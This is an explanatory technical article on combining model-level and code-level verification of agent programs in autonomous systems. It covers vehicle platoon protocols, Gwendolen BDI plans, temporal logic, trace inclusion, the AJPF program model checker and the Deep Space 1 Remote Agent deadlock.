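# Combining model-level and code-level verification of the agent programs in autonomous systems

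## Agent programs, temporal properties and two kinds of model checking

Combined model-level and code-level verification is a method for checking the software that makes the high-level decisions in an autonomous vehicle, robot or spacecraft. Verification means establishing that a system conforms to its requirements. Formal verification does this with logic and mathematics, and its most common form covers every possible behaviour of what it examines, whereas testing covers a sample. The combined method uses two tools. One examines the real decision-making code of a single vehicle against a simplified version of its surroundings. The other examines a model of the whole system, including its timing, in which a small stand-in replaces each vehicle's decision-making code. A mathematical argument then joins the two results. *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis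 and colleagues, 2017) develops this method for platoons, which are convoys of road vehicles that each automatically follow the vehicle in front. Both tools are needed because the first is too slow to handle several vehicles together, and the second works on a description of the code instead of the code itself.

### The hybrid agent architecture

A vehicle in a platoon must continually adjust its speed and steering to hold its distance to the vehicle ahead. Occasionally, it must also decide whether it may join or leave the platoon. Engineers can model both tasks as a hybrid automaton, which is a set of discrete states, each with its own equations for how quantities such as speed and position change while the system stays in that state. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that hybrid automata are poorly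 suited to complicated decisions, because one logical inference can become a series of physically identical states, and the tools that check hybrid automata handle large numbers of such states poorly.

The alternative is to split the software. In the hybrid agent architecture that Kamali and colleagues use, the bottom layer consists of feedback controllers, which repeatedly measure and correct the vehicle's state. The top layer is the decision-making agent, and "agent program" means its code. An abstraction layer between the two turns streams of sensor readings into discrete facts for the agent, and turns the agent's coarse commands ("change lane", "steering to automatic") into instructions the controllers can carry out.

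The abstraction layer deliberately discards much of the detail in the data it receives. A controller may store the vehicle's position as precise coordinates, while the agent needs only an indication of whether the vehicle is roughly where it should be. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, observe that an agent rarely, if ever, bases a choice on the exact value of a sensor. It relies on the layer underneath to send an alert, which is either on or off, when a value reaches some threshold. Exhaustive checking is conceivable for the agent because its inputs come from a finite list, whereas a vehicle can move along a road in infinitely many ways. Fisher and colleagues recommend mathematical analysis and simulation for the controllers, and tests in real environments for the hardware.

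The design can also be applied beyond road vehicles. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a very similar design for a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and takes radiation readings. An agent with explicit rules chooses the next waypoint, and machine learning is used only for narrower tasks such as classifying camera images.

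### Joining and leaving a platoon

A professional driver drives the lead vehicle, whose agent coordinates the platoon. The followers run under automatic control. In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018), a follower's agent program handles joining, leaving, switching the steering between manual and automatic, and setting a new distance to the vehicle in front. Joining is the most complicated. Suppose a vehicle is to enter the platoon just ahead of a member, X.

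1. The vehicle sends the leader a request with its intended position.
2. If the platoon has not reached its maximum length, the leader tells X to make space, about 17 metres of it.
3. When the leader learns that the space is there, it sends the joining vehicle an agreement.
4. The human driver of the joining vehicle changes lane.
5. Once the vehicle is in the correct lane, its agent switches the speed control to automatic and the vehicle closes up on the one ahead.
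6. At less than 20 metres, the agent switches the steering to automatic as well and reports to the leader.
7. The leader tells X to return to normal spacing, about 5 metres, and when X has done so it sends the new member a confirmation.

The distances come from an earlier version of the study, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*. Joining at the rear is simpler, since no vehicle has to make room. The leader agrees if the platoon is below its maximum length and no other vehicle is joining or leaving.

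To leave, a member asks the leader for authorisation, waits for it, and then drops back from the vehicle ahead. Once it reaches the maximum spacing, it switches speed and steering to manual, changes lane and notifies the leader.

Kamali and colleagues set five safety requirements on these procedures:

- A vehicle starts the lane change only after the leader has confirmed that it may join.
- Before automatic control comes on, a joining vehicle must approach the preceding vehicle in the correct lane.
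- Automatic steering comes on only when the joining vehicle is close enough to the one ahead.
- Except in an emergency, no vehicle leaves without the leader's authorisation.
- After authorisation, automatic control stays on until the vehicle has reached the maximum spacing.

Read literally, the second of these is hard to reconcile with step 5, where the automatic speed control brings the vehicle closer. The study instead checks a more modest property, that a vehicle whose agent has no record of a completed lane change never switches its speed control to automatic. Requirements written in English often need this kind of adjustment before a tool can work with them.

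The leader never allows one vehicle to join the platoon while another is leaving, which prevents a hazard that no follower could avoid alone. Suppose one vehicle drops back to leave while the vehicle right behind it drops back to let a newcomer in. If the first vehicle departs before the newcomer arrives, a very large gap opens in the platoon, and if the platoon then tries to close that gap, it may run into the newcomer.

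### Beliefs, goals and plans

The decision-making agent in the platoon follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Its beliefs are its information about itself, the other agents and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Although these terms are borrowed from how we talk about people, each one names a data structure in a BDI agent. A belief, for example, is an entry in a store that a verification tool can look up while the program runs. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network can also make decisions, but they object that the reasons for its actions are often opaque.

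Gwendolen is a BDI programming language whose designers had verification in mind. A Gwendolen programmer mainly writes plans, and every plan has the same shape:

`trigger : guard <- body`

The trigger is an event, the guard is a condition that must hold before the plan can start, and the body is a list of steps. Here is the first plan Kamali and colleagues wrote for a joining vehicle, piece by piece.

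The trigger is `+!joining(X, Y)`. The `+!` marks the arrival of a new goal, here that vehicle X joins the platoon in front of vehicle Y.

The guard has two conditions. `B name(X)` is true if the agent believes that its own name is X, which prevents it from acting on a goal meant for another vehicle. `~B join_agreement(X, Y)` is true if the agent has no belief that the leader has agreed. The `~` holds whenever the program cannot find or derive the fact, even if the leader has not refused.

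The plan body has four steps. The first two, `+!speed_contr(0)` and `+!steering_contr(0)`, put speed and steering under manual control. The third, a `.send` command, passes the request to the leader. The last is `*join_agreement(X, Y)`, where the star makes the plan pause until the agent holds the belief that follows it.

When the agreement arrives, the first plan has finished but the vehicle has not joined. Joining is an achievement goal in Gwendolen, which stays in place until the agent can conclude that it has been achieved, so the program looks for another plan with the same trigger. The first plan's guard is no longer true, but the second plan's is, because it requires an agreement and no completed lane change. The second plan issues the command `perf(changing_lane(1))` and then pauses until the lane change is complete. The later plans switch on speed and steering in the same way, each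 with a guard for its own stage. If all goes well, each plan runs at most once. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through, the first guard becomes true again, both controls return to manual, and a new request goes out.

An agent program executes its plans in a fixed loop called the reasoning cycle. It collects perceptions and messages and turns them into beliefs. It then takes the first intention in its queue, finds a plan for it if it has none yet, carries out one step, puts the intention at the back of the queue, and starts again. New information can therefore arrive between any two steps of a plan. A tool that searches every possible order of events will cover those that a programmer reading the plans from top to bottom would easily overlook.

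In its basic form, a BDI agent does not learn from experience or invent new plans. Kamali and colleagues list this as a drawback, although they assume a fixed library of plans for their own purposes. A fixed library is convenient for verification because the program being verified is the one that will later run.

### Always, eventually, unless

Most of the platoon requirements concern the order of events, which ordinary logic cannot express directly. Temporal logic adds operators for this. "Always p", written □p, means that p holds now and at every later moment. "Eventually p", written ◇p, means that p holds now or at some later moment. "p unless q", written p W q, means that p holds until q first holds, or forever if q never does.

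To these the logic for BDI agents adds operators for the contents of the agent. Write G for "the agent has the goal", B for "the agent believes" and D for "the agent performs the action". The first safety requirement then becomes, with the names shortened:

□ ( G join → ( ¬D change_lane W B agreement ) )

In other words, at every moment, if the agent has the goal of joining, it gives no lane-change command unless it has come to believe that the leader agrees. Kamali and colleagues also give a simpler property, under which an agent that never believes it has an agreement never changes lane. A program that changes lane first and receives the agreement ten seconds later would satisfy the simpler property, because the agreement does arrive, but it would violate the "unless" version. For brevity, Kamali and colleagues print several of their other properties in the simpler form and note that "unless"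 versions are possible.

Both of these are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A vehicle that stays parked satisfies them all, so liveness properties are also needed, to require that something good eventually happens. One liveness property in the platoon study is, roughly, that a vehicle with the goal of joining, and not yet in the correct lane, eventually starts its lane change, provided that the leader eventually answers its requests with an agreement. No code in the follower can force the leader to reply, so without this condition the property would fail through no fault of the follower's agent. A finite stretch of behaviour is enough to show that a safety property fails, but to show that a liveness property fails, a tool has to find an infinite run in which the good thing never happens, which in a finite system means finding a loop.

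These formulas describe what the agent believes and does, not what happens on the road. Dennis and colleagues deliberately check that the agent never believes that something bad happens, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. If a faulty sensor reports that a lane change is finished when the vehicle still straddles the line, the agent program can satisfy every formula while the vehicle is in danger. Fisher and colleagues defend this narrower aim because nobody has an exact model of the real world to check against, and because people judge one another in much the same way, by whether someone made the safest competent choice on the information they had. This defence is reasonable for the agent, but it does not address the faulty sensor.

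### Searching every behaviour

Model checking exhaustively searches the behaviours of a finite description of a system to see whether a property holds in each. *Verifiable Autonomy*, by Fisher and Dennis, explains it with a toy program that picks a number x at random from 1 to 4, then repeatedly adds one if x is below 2 or subtracts one if x is above 2, until x is 2. The property is that x eventually equals 2. The program has only four possible runs, which a person can check by eye: 1, 2; 2; 3, 2; and 4, 3, 2. A model checker instead negates the property to get "x never equals 2", builds a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs in which this is true, and looks for a run of the program that the automaton accepts. There is none, so the property holds. If there were one, the model checker would return it as a counterexample, which is often its most useful output because it shows the programmer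 how the failure happens.

The difficulty with model checking is the number of cases. Suppose an agent has three yes/no inputs: whether the leader has agreed, whether the lane change is complete, and whether the vehicle ahead is close enough. At each step there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. With n inputs there are 2 to the power n, so each additional input doubles the number. Over two steps the three inputs give 64 possible sequences, and over ten steps they give 8 to the power 10, or just over a billion. A model checker does not have to follow every sequence separately, because it can stop when it reaches a state it has already visited. But the number of states also multiplies with each added vehicle. Three vehicles with 8 combinations each have 512 joint combinations, and ten have just over a billion.

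This is state explosion, which Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, ranks as the number one problem in formal verification. According to the course notes, ten on/off memory cells have 1,024 states, which a modern tool can handle easily, while the 64-kibibyte cache in one core of an ordinary processor has about 2 to the power 512,000. Techniques developed over the past forty years have greatly reduced the problem but not solved it. For the platoon, Kamali and colleagues judged it infeasible to try every combination of incoming perceptions and messages even on a single agent.

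The search can run over a model of the system or over the program itself. In conventional model checking, somebody first writes a model in the checker's own language, and the tool explores that model. In program model checking, the tool runs the program, and wherever execution could go more than one way, it follows one branch, then backs up and follows the others. It can therefore catch a mistake in the code that a hand-written model would leave out. Visser, Havelund and colleagues made the case for this approach at NASA's Ames Research Center in *Model Checking Programs*, after some three decades in which most researchers had worked on special languages for their tools. Their program model checker for Java is Java PathFinder, and Agent JPF, or AJPF, extends it to BDI agents. AJPF is slower than conventional model checkers, with running times that Fisher and Dennis put at minutes and hours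 rather than seconds.

AJPF also cannot measure time, and a platoon needs deadlines. Timed automata, which Alur and Dill (1994) defined in *A theory of timed automata*, are the usual way to model deadlines. A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with a set of clocks that all advance together. A transition can reset a clock to zero, and it can have a condition on the clocks that must hold for the machine to take it. *A Tutorial on Uppaal 4.0* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2006), which introduces the model checker UPPAAL, gives the example of a lamp with one button. The first press turns the lamp on dimly and resets a clock. A second press within 5 time units makes it bright, and a later one turns it off. A condition on a transition permits the transition but does not force it, so a machine could stay in the same state forever. To prevent this, a state can have an invariant, such as "the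 clock reads at most 3", which forces the machine to leave before the clock passes 3. Together, the two kinds of condition can express, for example, that a channel delivers every message within 3 to 5 time units. Clocks take real-number values, so even the lamp has infinitely many states. Alur and Dill proved that these states can be sorted into finitely many groups without losing any possible order of events, which allows a model checker to search a timed automaton exhaustively.

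## Why a proof about a model does not carry over to the code

A model checker can establish that a hand-written model of the joining procedure never lets a vehicle change lane without an agreement. An engineer would then like to conclude the same about the agent program. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The model satisfies the property.
2. Every behaviour of the program is also a behaviour of the model.
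3. Therefore, the program satisfies the property.

The model checker establishes that the model satisfies a property. Concluding that the code satisfies it too requires a second premise linking the model to the code. The model checker cannot establish that premise, however thorough its search, because it works only on the model.

### Trace inclusion

To make the linking premise exact, take the events that matter to the property, such as receiving an agreement or changing lane, and ignore the rest. A trace is the list of these events, in order, from one complete run, whether the run goes on forever or stops for good. Write T(program) for the set of all traces the program can produce, and T(model) for the model's. The linking premise is then

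T(program) ⊆ T(model)

or, in words, every trace of the program is also a trace of the model. This relation is trace inclusion. A model that satisfies it is an over-approximation of the program, because it allows everything the program can do and possibly more.

If every trace of the code is also a trace of the model, then a property that holds on every trace of the model also holds on every trace of the code. This proves the transfer rule for both safety and liveness properties, and for any other property that must hold on every trace. The rule does not apply to a claim that something is possible, such as "a vehicle can join in the middle", because the run in which this happens may exist only in the model.

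A model can also have only some of the program's traces, which makes it an under-approximation. Any violation the checker finds in such a model is real, because the program can produce the same trace. If the checker finds none, there may still be a violation among the traces the model lacks. The same is true of testing. Many hand-written models both omit some of the program's traces and add others, so neither a pass nor a failure carries over to the program without further work.

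The extra traces in an over-approximation cause false alarms. The checker may return a counterexample that the program can never produce, and someone has to compare it with the code to rule it out. Dennis and colleagues accept these false alarms. They first check an agent against a coarse over-approximation of its environment, in which any combination of inputs can arrive, and then add assumptions about which inputs really occur.

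False alarms are especially common with liveness properties, because nothing useful happens in many of the extra traces. For instance, if a model allows the radio to lose any message, it includes a run in which the radio loses every message and no vehicle ever joins. The usual remedy is to add an assumption that excludes such runs, as the platoon study does by requiring that the leader eventually agrees. This makes the property easier to prove but removes traces from the model, so someone then has to show that the real leader and radio never produce them.

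Liveness is also why a trace has to come from a complete run. A program that halts immediately does nothing the model forbids, so it would pass if trace inclusion compared only the beginnings of runs. Every liveness result about the model would then seem to apply to it.

### A three-state model and a program with one more plan

Here is a toy model of the joining procedure, with three states:

`waiting --gain--> agreed --change--> moved`

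"Gain" is the moment the agent starts to believe that the leader agrees, and "change" is its lane-change command. The property is that the agent changes lane only while it believes that the leader agrees. The model either waits forever or produces the trace "gain, change", so the property holds for the model.

In a simplified version of Gwendolen's notation, a matching agent program needs two plans:

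`+!join : ~B agreement <- request, *agreement`

`+!join : B agreement <- indicate, change_lane`

This program is a cut-down version of the platoon's joining plans, with a step that turns on the indicator before the lane change. If the indicator does not count as a relevant event, the program has the same traces as the model, and the result proved for the model also holds for the program.

Now suppose that leaders can revoke an agreement, and that a programmer adds a plan to handle this:

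`+revoked : B agreement <- -agreement`

The new plan removes the agreement from the agent's beliefs. It looks like a safety improvement, but it makes the following run possible:

1. The agent has an agreement, and joining is the first intention in its queue. A revocation arrives and puts a second intention behind it.
2. In the same cycle, the agent picks the second joining plan, since the agreement is still among its beliefs. It turns on the indicator, and joining goes to the back of the queue.
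3. In the next cycle, the new plan removes the agreement.
4. In the cycle after that, joining continues where it left off, and the agent changes lane.

The agent tests a plan's guard only when the plan starts, so nothing prevents step 4. The resulting trace, "gain, lose, change", violates the property and does not occur in the model.

A careful modeller who hears about revocation might add a "lose" arrow from "agreed" back to "waiting". The checker would again report that the property holds, because the new model allows a lane change only from "agreed". This model describes what the programmer intended. To over-approximate the actual program, it would also have to allow a lane change after the agreement is lost, and a modeller would add that only after noticing the error in the code.

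The choice of property also matters. The bad trace satisfies the weaker requirement that the agent does not change lane unless an agreement has arrived, since one did arrive. Both requirements hold in the three-state model, so checking the model does not show that they differ.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In 1999, a similar gap between testing a condition and acting on it halted the Remote Agent, an AI system, while it was controlling NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. NASA had launched the probe in October 1998 to try out new technologies. The Remote Agent planned the spacecraft's activities from high-level goals, carried out the plans and diagnosed faults. The part that carried out the plans, the Executive, ran many tasks at once.

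In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, a group at NASA Ames checked part of the Executive with SPIN, a conventional model checker. As Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, the group condensed about 3,000 lines of LISP by hand into a 500-line model. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. The work uncovered five errors, four of which were concurrency errors, which appear only when tasks interleave in particular orders.

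One of these errors was in a background process that looks for faults affecting the running tasks. Before going to sleep, the process checks a counter for new events. If an event arrives after the check but before the process falls asleep, the process misses it and goes to sleep. The group suggested putting the check and the sleep in a critical section, code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes a deadlock that occurred in flight. The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of Monday, 17 May 1999. Around 7 a.m. the next day, it became apparent that the agent had not sent an expected command to stop the ion engine. Two concurrent threads of the Executive were deadlocked, each waiting for an event from the other. A missing critical section caused the deadlock, which had never occurred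 on the ground despite thousands of opportunities. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the team met its remaining objectives that Friday with a new six-hour scenario.

The Ames group obtained the source code and gave itself a weekend to find the error without help. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second team, which did not know where the suspected error was, modelled the relevant part in Java. An early version of Java PathFinder, which translated Java into SPIN's modelling language, then reported the deadlock. The search was not quite blind, because members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997.

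The deadlock followed the same pattern but was in a different part of the Executive. Programmers wrote that part after the 1997 check had ended, so the check could not have caught the deadlock. Havelund and colleagues add that their purpose in 1997 was to evaluate the method, and that they lacked the resources to verify the whole Executive.

Neither of the group's models came with a proof of trace inclusion. In the Java model, for instance, the event counter went from 2 back to 0 to keep the number of states small. It therefore returned to the same value after three events, while the counter in the flight software kept rising. The group later built a tool that constructs an over-approximation automatically. It replaces the counts with yes/no facts about them, such as whether the task's count equals the event's count. If the two are equal when an event arrives, they become unequal. If they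 were already unequal, that fact alone does not determine whether they are now equal, so the model checker tries both possibilities. One may be impossible in the real program, but the abstraction omits no real behaviour. Havelund and colleagues warn that if the user chooses the facts badly, the abstraction is too rough to preserve the property of interest.

### How the linking premise fails in practice

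A model can leave out code that matters. The 1997 model kept the operations on one table and omitted most other details, and Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that the omitted details may have contained errors. Every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code, which is good evidence that the model did not produce false alarms, but does not show that they found every error in the code.

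Translation by hand adds the risk that the translator writes down what the code should do rather than what it does, as in the model with the "lose" arrow. Even a faithful translation can go wrong if the two languages or machines treat the same instruction differently. Nayak and colleagues had early problems because the Lisp and C compilers made different assumptions about how data was laid out in memory. They also had to change how Lisp switched between threads, because the original method conflicted with the design of the flight software. That change would have invalidated a precise model that relied on the old switching pattern, but not an over-approximation that allowed a switch at any moment.

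A proof about a model does not cover code that has changed since the model was built. The Remote Agent team had the same problem with tests, which it relied on instead of proofs. Before the flight, a board had to approve every change to the software, and it rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. Each bug fix altered a system that had already been through several rounds of testing, and the team had less and less time to repeat them.

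The surroundings can also differ from what the engineers assumed. The engineers who tested the Remote Agent's planner assumed that the spacecraft would need at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns could take over an hour. In flight, the planner also received a different file of asteroid targets from the one used on the ground, though it handled the change. In the platoon, a model in which every lane change succeeds would not show what the agent does when one fails. Unjustified assumptions can undermine even a machine-checked proof, and researchers have found bugs caused by such assumptions in verified distributed systems. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that nobody can model unknown aspects of an environment, so designers have to rely on their expectations.

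### Code is also a description

Checking the program itself avoids translating it by hand, but a program is still only a description of what a machine should do. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof of correctness shows only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. He would call this "relative consistency". If a specification requires two numbers whose product is 14, a program that returns 1 and 14 satisfies it, even though whoever wrote the specification probably wanted 2 and 7. The lane-change requirement has the same flaw, because it accepts a revoked agreement.

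Smith worries more about how the descriptions relate to the world. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar signals had bounced off the rising moon. The designers had not considered the moon, so a formal specification would have omitted it too, and a proof would not have revealed the problem.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, goes further. An algorithm is a logical structure, so we can prove things about it, but a running program is a physical process, and we can learn how a physical process behaves only from experience. Fetzer concludes that completely reliable verification of programs is impossible even in theory. Ten researchers responded angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a goal that the field did not have, arguing that its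 publications carefully stated the limits of proofs. Fetzer answered that the goal could be found in the work of Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that the text of a program is in principle enough to determine all the consequences of running it. Hoare's sentence also included the words "in any given environment", which some quotations in the debate left out.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise summarises a letter in which Bevier and two co-authors argue that if the analysis goes down to the logic gates, the mathematical description is very close to the physical machine. Barwise agrees with Fetzer that a theorem about a model is not a theorem about a machine, but the same is true throughout applied mathematics, and our models of computers are unusually good. On this view, each level that a proof covers is one less that people have to trust. Checking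 an agent's source code removes the gap between design and code. Checking the machine code, as Onderka (2024) does in *Abstraction-Based Machine-Code Program Verification*, also removes the need to trust the compiler.

This reply is convincing about the computer but weaker about its surroundings. Barwise says that users and environments are far harder to model than computers, and that many bugs in released software come from situations nobody anticipated. A checker needed only the code and the assumption that an event can arrive at any moment to find the deadlock. But somebody had to anticipate the moonrise to prevent the false alarm in Greenland, because checking the code could not have revealed it.

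### Why certification needs evidence about the code

Certification is a practical reason to examine the code as well as the design, because a certificate applies to a product, and the product runs the code. Kamali and colleagues developed their method with safety certification in mind, following ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They note that platoons go beyond existing certification requirements for human-controlled vehicles, because the vehicles can act autonomously. Once an agent program makes some of the driver's decisions, a certifier needs grounds to trust those decisions, including the ones that depend on details missing from the design. Havelund and colleagues note more generally that code always contains more detail than a design, and that any of this detail can contribute to a failure.

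The evidence also has to apply to the version of the code that will run. The Remote Agent team quickly wrote a fix for the deadlock, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They kept the version with the known error, which they thought very unlikely to recur, and the team prepared a contingency procedure in case it did. A check that runs directly on the program makes such choices easier, since engineers can repeat it after an edit without first rewriting a model.

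Kamali and colleagues verified the same agent code that they used in simulation and in real-world tests. Their result still assumes that the vehicle's controllers and its interactions with the environment work correctly, and they say that verifying a real system always requires some abstraction. Leahy and colleagues illustrate the remaining difficulty with the rule that a vehicle must stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. The vehicle has to perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop and then brake, and engineers describe each of these steps in different terms. Verifying the agent program covers only the decision, so showing that the vehicle obeys the rule also requires an argument that connects all three steps.

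## How a program model checker examines agent code

To check an agent program directly, a tool has to run it in every way it could run. An ordinary computer cannot do this because when several continuations are possible, such as when two tasks are both ready to run, it takes one and cannot go back to try the others. Java programs are easier to control because they run on a virtual machine, which is a program that imitates a computer. The virtual machine executes bytecode, the simple instructions that a Java compiler produces. Dennis and colleagues point out that a modified virtual machine can steer a program through all its executions. JPF has such a virtual machine, and AJPF adds what BDI agents require.

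When AJPF checks a Gwendolen program, four layers of software run on top of one another:

1. the Gwendolen program, with its plans, initial beliefs and initial goals
2. a Gwendolen interpreter written in Java, which carries out the reasoning cycle
3. JPF's virtual machine, which runs the interpreter
4. an ordinary Java virtual machine, which runs JPF, since JPF is also a Java program

On the vehicle the third layer is missing, and the interpreter runs directly on an ordinary virtual machine.

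### Plans and beliefs as Java data

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a collection of Java classes for building interpreters. Earlier work had translated agents written in one BDI language, AgentSpeak, into the input language of a model checker. This was tedious and error-prone, and every other agent language would have needed its own translation. The AIL instead supplies the parts that BDI languages share: stores for beliefs, plans, intentions and messages, and rules for common steps such as adding a belief or selecting a plan. To support a new language, a programmer arranges these rules into that language's reasoning cycle and writes any that are missing. This took about two weeks for GOAL, another BDI language. Gwendolen began as a by-product of the early design work on the AIL.

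The most complicated structure in the AIL is the intention, which is a table of steps still to be carried out. Suppose vehicle f3 wants to join the platoon in front of vehicle f1. When the goal first arrives, its intention has a single row, with a marker for "no plan yet" where the step should be. Once the interpreter has selected the first joining plan, the table looks like this:

| Event that led to the step | Step |
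|---|---|
| `+!joining(f3, f1)` | `+!speed_contr(0)` |
| `+!joining(f3, f1)` | `+!steering_contr(0)` |
| `+!joining(f3, f1)` | send the request to the leader |
| `+!joining(f3, f1)` | `*join_agreement(f3, f1)` |

The full table also has a column for guards and one for the values of variables. The AIL has no separate list of goals, so a tool checks whether the agent has a goal by looking through the events in the agent's intentions. It then looks for the "no plan yet" marker to check whether the agent has a plan for that goal.

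### Going back to try the other choices

JPF's virtual machine stores a backtrack point wherever execution could continue in more than one way. It can later restore the program's whole state from that point and try another branch. Backtrack points arise when any of several threads (parts of a program that run side by side) could go next, and when the program makes a random choice. A random yes or no gives two branches, but a random decimal number would give up to 2^64, so the environment model has to draw its random choices from short lists.

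JPF abandons a branch when it reaches a state it has already visited, but it treats two states as the same only if all their stored data match. If the interpreter kept a harmless count of its reasoning cycles, for example, every state would be new and the search might never end. The programmers of the AIL therefore mark such data for JPF to ignore. They also put some of the Java code in atomic sections, where JPF stores no backtrack points, because the order of the low-level instructions there makes no difference to the agent.

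These measures greatly reduce the number of states visited and the running time. In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, Bordini, Dennis and colleagues checked that a single agent eventually picks up a block. Plain JPF visited 11,080 states and took about seven minutes, while AJPF visited 11 states and took four seconds.

The agent and the environment model have to be part of the same Java program and run on one machine, because AJPF relies on Java's own threads. The agents of a platoon run on separate vehicles, so a programmer has to represent the radio links between them inside that program.

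### One reasoning cycle of the joining agent

Suppose f3's agent has sent its request, and the only row left in its intention is the wait for an agreement. The environment model can deliver the agreement at any time. The property to check is that the agent does not change lane unless it believes it has an agreement. Before the search starts, AJPF extracts three propositions from the property: the agent has the goal of joining, it believes it has an agreement, and it performs the lane change. One cycle proceeds as follows.

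1. The interpreter requests new perceptions and messages from the environment model, which chooses at random whether the agreement has arrived. JPF stores a backtrack point. Say that it tries "yes" first.
2. The interpreter adds `join_agreement(f3, f1)` to the agent's beliefs.
3. The interpreter takes the joining intention from the queue. The wait is over, so it removes that row and puts the intention at the back of the queue.
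4. The cycle is complete, and AJPF tests the three propositions against the agent's data. The goal and the belief are true, and the action is false.
5. JPF gives the new state a number. A listener, which is a piece of code that follows JPF's progress from the ordinary virtual machine, records the number, the three truth values and the transition that led there.
6. The listener compares the new state with an automaton that describes violations of the property.

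In the following cycles the interpreter selects the second joining plan, switches the controls to manual and issues the lane-change command. JPF later returns to the choice in step 1 and tries "no". The agent does not change in that branch, so the cycle ends in the waiting state that JPF has already visited, and JPF stops exploring the branch. The listener still records a transition from the waiting state to itself. This loop represents the run in which the leader never replies, and AJPF needs it to check liveness properties.

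The work is split between two virtual machines mainly for speed. JPF's machine is slow, and the search for loops may have to visit the same state several times, so the listener runs this search in the faster, ordinary machine, on a small graph of numbers and truth values. The listener cannot easily inspect a belief store inside JPF's machine, but it can read simple values there. Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* that AJPF therefore has three linked objects for each proposition. The first, in JPF's machine, searches the agent's data to work out whether the proposition is true. It writes the answer into a true/false field of the second, which is also in JPF's machine, and the third reads that field from outside.

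AJPF usually tests the propositions only at the end of each reasoning cycle. This greatly reduces the number of states, but Bordini and colleagues warn that users must not write properties that depend on changes within a cycle. For example, if a perception adds a belief and the plan step in the same cycle removes it, the belief does not appear in any state AJPF examines.

### The property language

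A property in AJPF's language has one of these forms:

`φ ::= B(ag, f) | G(ag, f) | I(ag, f) | A(ag, f) | P(f) | φ ∨ φ | ¬φ | φ U φ | φ R φ`

Here `ag` is the name of an agent and `f` is a simple fact without variables, such as `join_agreement(f3, f1)`. The last two forms are the temporal operators "until" and "release", from which "always", "eventually" and "unless" can all be built. The first five refer to data in the running program:

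| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| `B(ag, f)` (belief) | `f` is among the agent's beliefs or follows from them by the program's reasoning rules |
| `G(ag, f)` (goal) | `f` is among the agent's goals |
| `I(ag, f)` (intention) | `f` is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| `A(ag, f)` (action) | the last action that changed the environment was `f`, and `ag` performed it |
| `P(f)` (percept) | `f` is there to be perceived in the environment model |

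The belief operator also covers what an agent can derive with its reasoning rules. The platoon program has a rule that lets a vehicle conclude that it has joined once it knows its own name and has recorded that the platoon is in order. The belief operator is then true for `joining(f3, f1)`, although the belief store contains no such entry.

The percept operator does not depend on whether the agent has perceived anything, so it can describe a faulty sensor. Dennis, Fisher and Webster give the example of an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects only 90% of possible collisions. AJPF verified that whenever the agent believes there will be a collision, it eventually takes evasive action. The property fails if the condition is changed to "a collision is perceptible", because the radar sometimes misses the other aircraft.

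Several restrictions keep the language simple. A temporal operator cannot appear inside a belief, so a property can state that the agent will eventually believe it has an agreement, but not that it now believes an agreement will eventually come. An agent's beliefs also cannot be about another agent's beliefs. Facts have no variables, so a requirement on all vehicles needs a separate formula for each one. The language has no operator for "at the next step", partly because it is often unclear what counts as the next step of a BDI program. It also has no probabilities and no clocks, so a property can state that the agent eventually switches to manual, but not that it does so within five seconds.

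### From a platoon property to a search

The first safety requirement of Kamali and colleagues, in which D is the action operator, is

□ ( G join → ( ¬D change_lane W B agreement ) )

AJPF looks for violations, so it needs the negation. "p unless q" fails exactly when p becomes false before q has ever been true. The negation is therefore

◇ ( G join ∧ ( ¬B agreement U ( D change_lane ∧ ¬B agreement ) ) )

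In a violating run, the agent has the goal at some moment, and it has no belief in an agreement from then through a moment when it changes lane.

AJPF turns this formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite runs and accepts those that pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Three states are enough here:

- **Watching.** The automaton can stay here for as long as it likes. When the agent has the goal but no agreement, it can move to "suspicious", or straight to "violated" if the agent is also changing lane.
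- **Suspicious.** It can stay here only while the agent has no agreement. If the agent changes lane in that time, it moves to "violated".
- **Violated.** This is the accepting state, and the automaton stays here forever.

The listener pairs each state of the program with the states the automaton could be in. If the agreement arrives while the automaton is in "suspicious", that attempt to find a violation ends, but another can begin later from "watching". The property holds if no run of the program ever leads to "violated". If a run does, the path to "violated" is the counterexample.

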